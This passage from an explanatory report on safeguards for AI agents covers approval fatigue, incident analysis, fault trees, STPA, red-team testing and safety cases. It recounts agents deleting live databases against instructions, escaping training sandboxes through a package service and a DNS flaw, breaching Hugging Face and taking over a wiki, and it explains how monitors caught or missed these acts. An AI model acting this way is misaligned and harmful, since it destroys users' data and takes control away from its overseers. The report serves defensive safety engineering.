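The evidence that people approve AI agents' requests by habit comes mainly from other kinds of automation. Reid and colleagues cite a 1997 article on how people use and misuse automation and a 2022 review of overreliance on AI. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had regularly used Autopilot for months. On his fatal trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite 13 warnings. The case shows how far attention can lapse,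 but it concerns one driver, and neither group measured how often people approve agents' requests by habit.

If ten agents each ask for approval every five minutes, one reviewer receives 120 requests an hour and has 30 seconds for each, without a break. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting this load and pausing less important agents when requests exceed the limit. Automatic rules can settle low-risk, reversible requests, which leaves people more time for the rest. Reid and colleagues also suggest slipping known bad requests into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch, and reserving some decisions entirely for people so that they stay in practice.

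### What a late safeguard can still do

A reviewer who arrives 66 seconds after the records are deleted is too late to prevent that deletion, so the shop should not count her among the layers that prevent it. But many harms build up over time, and she can limit those. Suppose the agent starts sending a wrong refund notice to 10,000 customers, one each second. A reviewer who stops it after 75 seconds spares more than 99 per cent of them. If the agent could send all the notices at once, she would spare nobody, so a limit on the sending rate makes her more useful even if she responds no faster.

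Late detection can also preserve evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration. The system logged the export only after the data had left. With a good log, the firm could still identify the affected customers and warn them.

The third use is to stop incidents from recurring. After each repair, AIR has the model write a new rule that blocks similar plans before the agent acts on them. Xiao and colleagues ran samples of risky tasks three times, keeping and refining these rules between rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 in 100 coding tasks, from 67 to 5 to 2 in 100 household tasks, and from 8 to 1 to 0 in 50 browser tasks. Because the tasks were the same in each round, the results show that AIR can prevent repeat incidents but are weaker evidence that it can prevent new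 kinds. Writing a rule took between 36 and 94 seconds on average, which is too long to help with the incident that prompted it.

People can also learn from incidents, if they act on them. The 13-hour Kiro outage was at least the second such disruption at AWS within a few months, and the company tightened its review requirements only after that outage. If the earlier disruption had a similar cause, even a slow review at that point might have prevented the Kiro outage.

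## How to find out whether a safeguard is in the right place

To decide which safeguard to change after an incident, investigators usually start by asking which one would have interrupted the failure if it had worked properly. If an existing safeguard would have done so, the company should repair it. If none would have, the company needs one somewhere else. At PocketOS, improving the confirmation steps in Railway's dashboard would not have helped, because the deletion never went through the dashboard.

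### Rerunning the failure

Without rerunning a failure, we can only guess whether a safeguard would have caught it. OpenAI came close to a rerun after the attack on Hugging Face when it replayed the agents' recorded activity with its new monitoring in place, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

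This is good evidence that the monitoring is on the failure path and early enough to be useful. It isn't evidence that anybody would have stopped the run, since staff had let a run continue after an earlier alert. Live agents might also have changed course in response to a new safeguard, which a recording cannot show.

Most investigators cannot rerun anything, so they depend on records. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) distinguish faults in how developers built the system, problems in the agent's surroundings, and the agent's own errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Public incident databases usually lack this material because reporting is voluntary and the logs may be sensitive. Without Cursor's logs, for example,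 nobody can determine whether its guardrail examined the PocketOS deletion.

### The earliest layer that could have helped

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies the counterfactual question to 62 incidents involving AI agents, 48 of them from 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. It divides a company's control over its agents into four layers. For each incident, it records the earliest layer that would have interrupted the failure if that layer had worked correctly, and lists any other contributing layers as secondary.

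| Layer | Typical controls | Earliest layer that would have helped | Involved at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual agent | Guardrails, narrow permissions, automatic cut-offs | 52 incidents (84%) | 85% |
| Groups of agents | Limits on shared memory and on errors spreading | 7 incidents (11%) | 27% |
| Human oversight | People with the time, knowledge and authority to step in | 2 incidents (3%) | 69% |
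| Operations | Monitoring, controlled releases, rollback | 1 incident (2%) | 79% |

The coding rule explains much of the contrast between the last two columns. Suppose a reviewer approves a deletion without reading it, and the agent's account had deletion rights it didn't need. Narrower rights would have stopped the deletion, so the incident is counted under the individual agent layer, although the reviewer also failed. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that the rule itself pushes incidents towards this layer. The 84 per cent therefore does not mean that oversight rarely fails, or that companies should spend most of their effort on individual agents.

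Counting every layer involved corrects for this, but the figures for oversight and operations are shaky. Of the 43 incidents that involve human oversight, 41 do so only through a secondary code, as do 48 of the 49 that involve operations. The researchers used language models from two companies to read the reports and checked how far the models agreed. The secondary codes had an average overlap of 0.173, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The first author settled the disagreements, so a different person might have reached quite different percentages. The set of incidents also grew from 50 to 62 after the second model's reading.

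The layers are also too broad to settle where a safeguard should go. A filter on what the model reads and a limit on what its account may delete both belong to the individual agent, but the filter acts at the start of a route and the limit acts at the end. The earliest safeguard isn't always the best one to add. At PocketOS, a narrower token would have stopped that deletion, but a delay on all deletions also protects customers who haven't yet noticed that their tokens allow too much.

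### Failures without an attacker

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events. In 92 of them, the system failed without anyone planting a malicious instruction or otherwise provoking the failure, and 87 of these caused real harm. In July 2025, for instance, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to make changes, and despite repeated instructions not to.

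Developers often test agents only against attacks. Each of the 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a widely used benchmark, contains an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool's output. A filter that removed every such instruction would get a perfect score, but it would not have prevented the Replit deletion, which involved no such instruction. Passing a test like this can show that a safeguard is in the right place to stop those attacks, but not that it is in the right place to stop the agent's own mistakes.

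Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the conditions for recovery, without using any malicious text. The shop could give its agent an ordinary clean-up task and access to both the live database and a test copy whose name differs by one letter.

The figure of 92 overstates the evidence about software agents, because 44 of those records concern physical machines without a generative model. The catalogue has 81 records of real harm involving generative systems that acted themselves, and 34 of those records, still a large share, had no adversary. However, Kumar and colleagues stress that their catalogue reflects what people chose to disclose, so it cannot give failure rates. They also declare a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents.

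### Hindsight and near misses

A safeguard proposed after a failure should cover the route the agent took and other routes to the same harm. The route taken looks obvious once investigators know how the failure unfolded. The PocketOS agent, for example, found a token in a file, and investigators would be right to recommend removing that token. But before the deletion, the file was one of many things on the machine, and the next agent may find something else.

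Incident reports come mostly from failures that got through. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that hold. For 390 of their 487 records, the sources contain no information about how the controls performed. Bouke's audit of 22 incidents had the same gap.

Near misses can help fill gaps in a record of losses, and aviation collects them along with accidents. Suppose the shop's database server refused 40 deletions by the agent last year. The shop lost nothing, but each command had already got past the approval rule or avoided it. From the log, the shop could see that it was relying on a single safeguard, which it could not learn from a list of losses.

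OpenAI has moved some way towards reporting such cases. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), the company will regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour, and has promised criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach. This came after Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and that the company had known about the takeover and chosen not to disclose it. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants companies to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. This would produce many more reports, but they would show which safeguards were stopping the attempts.

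### Fault trees

An incident reveals one route to failure, usually after the harm, while a fault tree is a way to look for routes beforehand. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top of a page and works out what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and so on down to events that need no further explanation. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that have to occur together.

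A minimal cut set in a fault tree is a set of basic events that are together enough to cause the top event, but not enough if any one of them is removed. The name is confusing because a cut in the drawing of routes blocks every route to a harm, while a cut set describes one way for the harm to happen. The shortest cut sets deserve attention first because they require the fewest events.

### A coding agent with access to the database

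Suppose the shop has a coding agent maintain its website. The agent can edit the website's code, run scripts and query the live database. The event at the top of the tree is "production data lost", which the shop defines as customer records disappearing from that database. Backups matter only after this event, so they belong on the right-hand side of a bow-tie diagram.

The analyst starts at the database and works back towards the agent. The records disappear if either the database server carries out a command to delete them or the storage company deletes the volume that holds them.

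She then looks for everyone who could give either order. The storage company accepts deletions from anyone with the shop's access token, and a copy of the token is on the agent's machine. The database server has three accounts. The agent's account cannot delete anything, and although the administrator's can, the agent cannot reach its password. The third account belongs to the deployment system, which installs new versions of the website. Some new versions need a change to the structure of the database, which the deployment system makes by running a file of database commands called a migration. Its account has deletion rights so that it can run these migrations.

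Finally, she considers how the agent could cause each of these orders. Writing migrations is part of its job.

| Route to lost data | Approval rule for the database tool | Limited account for the agent | Two-day hold at the storage company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database tool, then database server | crossed | crossed | not crossed |
| Script, then database server | not crossed | crossed | not crossed |
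| Script with the saved token, then storage company | not crossed | not crossed | crossed |
| Migration, then deployment system, then database server | not crossed | not crossed | not crossed |

The route through the deployment system has no safeguard. The agent only edits a text file, and the deployment system later runs the commands in that file under the system's own account. The agent's limited account restricts only requests made in the agent's name, so it protects the database server less than it seemed to.

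Let r₁ to r₄ stand for the agent sending a deletion along each route in the table, and let a, c and h stand for failures of the approval rule, the account limit and the hold. The fault tree then reduces to:

data lost = (r₁ and a and c) or (r₂ and c) or (r₃ and h) or r₄

Each term is a minimal cut set. The last one contains no safeguard failure, so the shop can lose its data even if all three safeguards work.

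The shop can close the gap by having an employee approve every migration that deletes data. It should put this rule in the deployment system's settings, not in the website's code, which the agent can edit. If m stands for a failure of this review, the last term becomes (r₄ and m).

Starting at the database made the search manageable, because checking three accounts and one storage contract is much less work than checking everything a coding agent might do.

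### When nothing breaks

A fault tree consists mainly of failures, so an analyst can easily overlook harm that occurs while every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such cases. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and draws a diagram of who controls what, including the commands and feedback between them. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a loss in particular circumstances, and works out why a controller might give them. A missing command also counts as unsafe if it causes harm.

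| Kind of unsafe control action | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| A command that should not have been given | The deployment system runs a migration that deletes the customer table |
| A command that was needed but never came | Nobody cancels a mistaken deletion during the two-day hold |
| A command at the wrong time or in the wrong order | A migration deletes the old address table before copying its contents to the new one |
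| A command that stops too soon or continues too long | A script for removing test records runs on into real ones |

The migration that deletes data before copying it is hard to find with a fault tree because each command is acceptable on its own. The shop wants both the copying and the deletion, the deployment account has permission to run them, and an employee who reviews the migration expects to see both. A trial run on a copy of the database would expose the mistake.

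STPA also covers what a controller believes about the thing it controls, such as the operators' false belief at Three Mile Island that the relief valve had closed. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy has a similar problem. Better feedback could help. For example, the server could return the database's name and the number of affected records before making a change permanent.

The method requires more judgement than a fault tree, and two teams may draw quite different diagrams of the same system. It also does not produce probabilities, so it cannot replace the calculations used for protection layers.

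### Tests that assume the model will not cooperate

Any diagram depends on what its author believes about the system, so the shop has to test it. A script should take the model's place, as in the scripted runs of *Ring-0 by Default*, and attempt the deletion along each route on a disposable copy of the system. The tester then checks whether the records are still there.

Scripts cover only the routes somebody has thought of. To look for others, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its September guidelines extend these attempts to every service a model could touch during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That would have included the package service that agents used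 to reach Hugging Face.

A search that finds no way past a safeguard is limited evidence that the safeguard works. If n independent attempts all fail, the chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 failures, that is 1 per cent, which is too high if agents will make thousands of attempts. The figure also applies only to the model that did the searching, and if that model hardly tried, it could fail every time even against a weak boundary.

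Testers can find out how much depends on each safeguard by disabling one at a time. Suppose the shop has added its review of migrations and all four safeguards work. Testers switch off one safeguard in the disposable copy, run the script along all four routes, then switch the safeguard back on and repeat this with the next.

| Safeguard switched off | Route that opens |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Approval rule | None |
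| Limited account | Script to database server |
| Two-day hold | Script to storage company |
| Review of migrations | Deployment system |

Three of the four safeguards are each the only protection on some route. Switching off the fourth, the approval rule, opens no route, because the limited account also covers the database tool. The rule still adds protection, since switching off both would also open the route through that tool. Detecting this requires testing safeguards in pairs, which adds six tests for four safeguards and 45 for ten.

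Testing can leave a safeguard disabled, as it did at Buncefield, so each test should end with a check that the safeguard is back on. Telukunta and colleagues recommend regular drills in which staff stop agents without warning or feed them false tool responses. They report, from running agents in large companies, that stop controls and rollbacks stayed useful only when staff practised using them, but they give no figures.

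The shop can run the scripted tests automatically whenever somebody adds a tool, credential or permission, and block the change if a deletion gets through. It should repeat the search for unknown routes when it changes the model. The tests should also run on a schedule, because nobody may notice when an employee saves a token by hand. Repeating old tests is not enough after a repair, as OpenAI learned when agents found a second flaw in its package service.

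### Safety cases

A safety case combines the diagrams and test results into an argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers adopt them.

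To claim that no single failure lets its coding agent remove customer records, the shop would have to show that it has found every action that can remove them, that each route to removal crosses at least two working safeguards, and that no shared cause disables both. The tests have already shown that three routes have only one safeguard, which a list of the shop's four safeguards would not have revealed. The shop must therefore add protection or make a weaker claim.

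OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover this kind of training, not the deployment of finished models.

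*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the training. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The automatic pause is a sensible precaution against unread alerts, but it wouldn't prevent a mistaken decision to continue.

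thezvi called the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on enumeration. The shop's coding agent illustrates the concern, since every safeguard on its original list was present and working while one route stood open.

OpenAI reported on 18 November that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before its release. Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that the assessors' work is meant to complement the safety cases. Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers'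 intentions and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind that behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

By 1 December, OpenAI was proposing that every company demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set capability limit. It did not specify how anyone would enforce this.

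Outside assessors are important because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote it had missed the danger, partly because they had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

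### Routes that nobody can list

The shop's safety case claims that the shop has found every action that can remove customer records, and this is its hardest claim to support. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general reason to doubt such claims in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems have so many interacting parts that their designers cannot foresee all the combinations, and that these parts are so tightly connected that trouble spreads before anyone understands it. He called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

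Leveson agrees that analysts cannot list every chain of events, and adds that many accidents involve no broken component. But she rejects Perrow's pessimism. In her view, designers can decide what the system must never do and enforce those limits without predicting every way of violating them.

The objection is stronger for agents. An agent that chooses among 20 tools at each of ten steps has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about ten trillion, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. Anyone listing the routes out of OpenAI's sandboxes beforehand would probably have classed the package service as a safeguard rather than a route.

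The best reply is to check actions at the resource, where every harmful sequence has to end. A database server rule that stopped every account from deleting customer records would have covered the migration before anyone had thought of it. But the shop still has to identify the resources and define the harm. The rule would not stop an agent from replacing every address with a blank, because that deletes no records. The shop could also limit how many records can change at once, but this would block a legitimate correction to thousands of postcodes. Under the deletion rule, customers who ask the shop to erase their data would have to wait for an administrator.

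Denying everything by default protects against some actions that nobody foresaw, because nobody has permitted them. The operator only has to list what the agent may do, and that list is much shorter than a list of what it must not do. The agent can still misuse something on the list, as agents did with the package service. Denying by default also slows ordinary work, because the agent has to wait for someone to extend the list whenever it needs a new software library or a supplier's new website. Each addition may open another route for misuse.

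The most thorough option is to remove the capability. The shop could give its coding agent a copy of the database with invented customers, take the storage token off its machine and cut its connection to the live systems. It would also have to stop deploying the agent's code automatically, because a migration in that code could still reach the real records. The agent could then no longer investigate faults that appear only with real data, and an employee would have to check and install each new version of the website.

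OpenAI has made this kind of sacrifice on a larger scale. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then let them run code again in a more limited way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter requirements caused significant costs and delays to research, and that many workloads were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI has since decided that it should train frontier models without live internet access.

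Deciding to remove a capability is also easier than being sure that it has gone. In September, a model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses, and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. The monitors check the model's behaviour for signs of unauthorised access, so they can be useful even when nobody has foreseen the route. They add an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models they watch.
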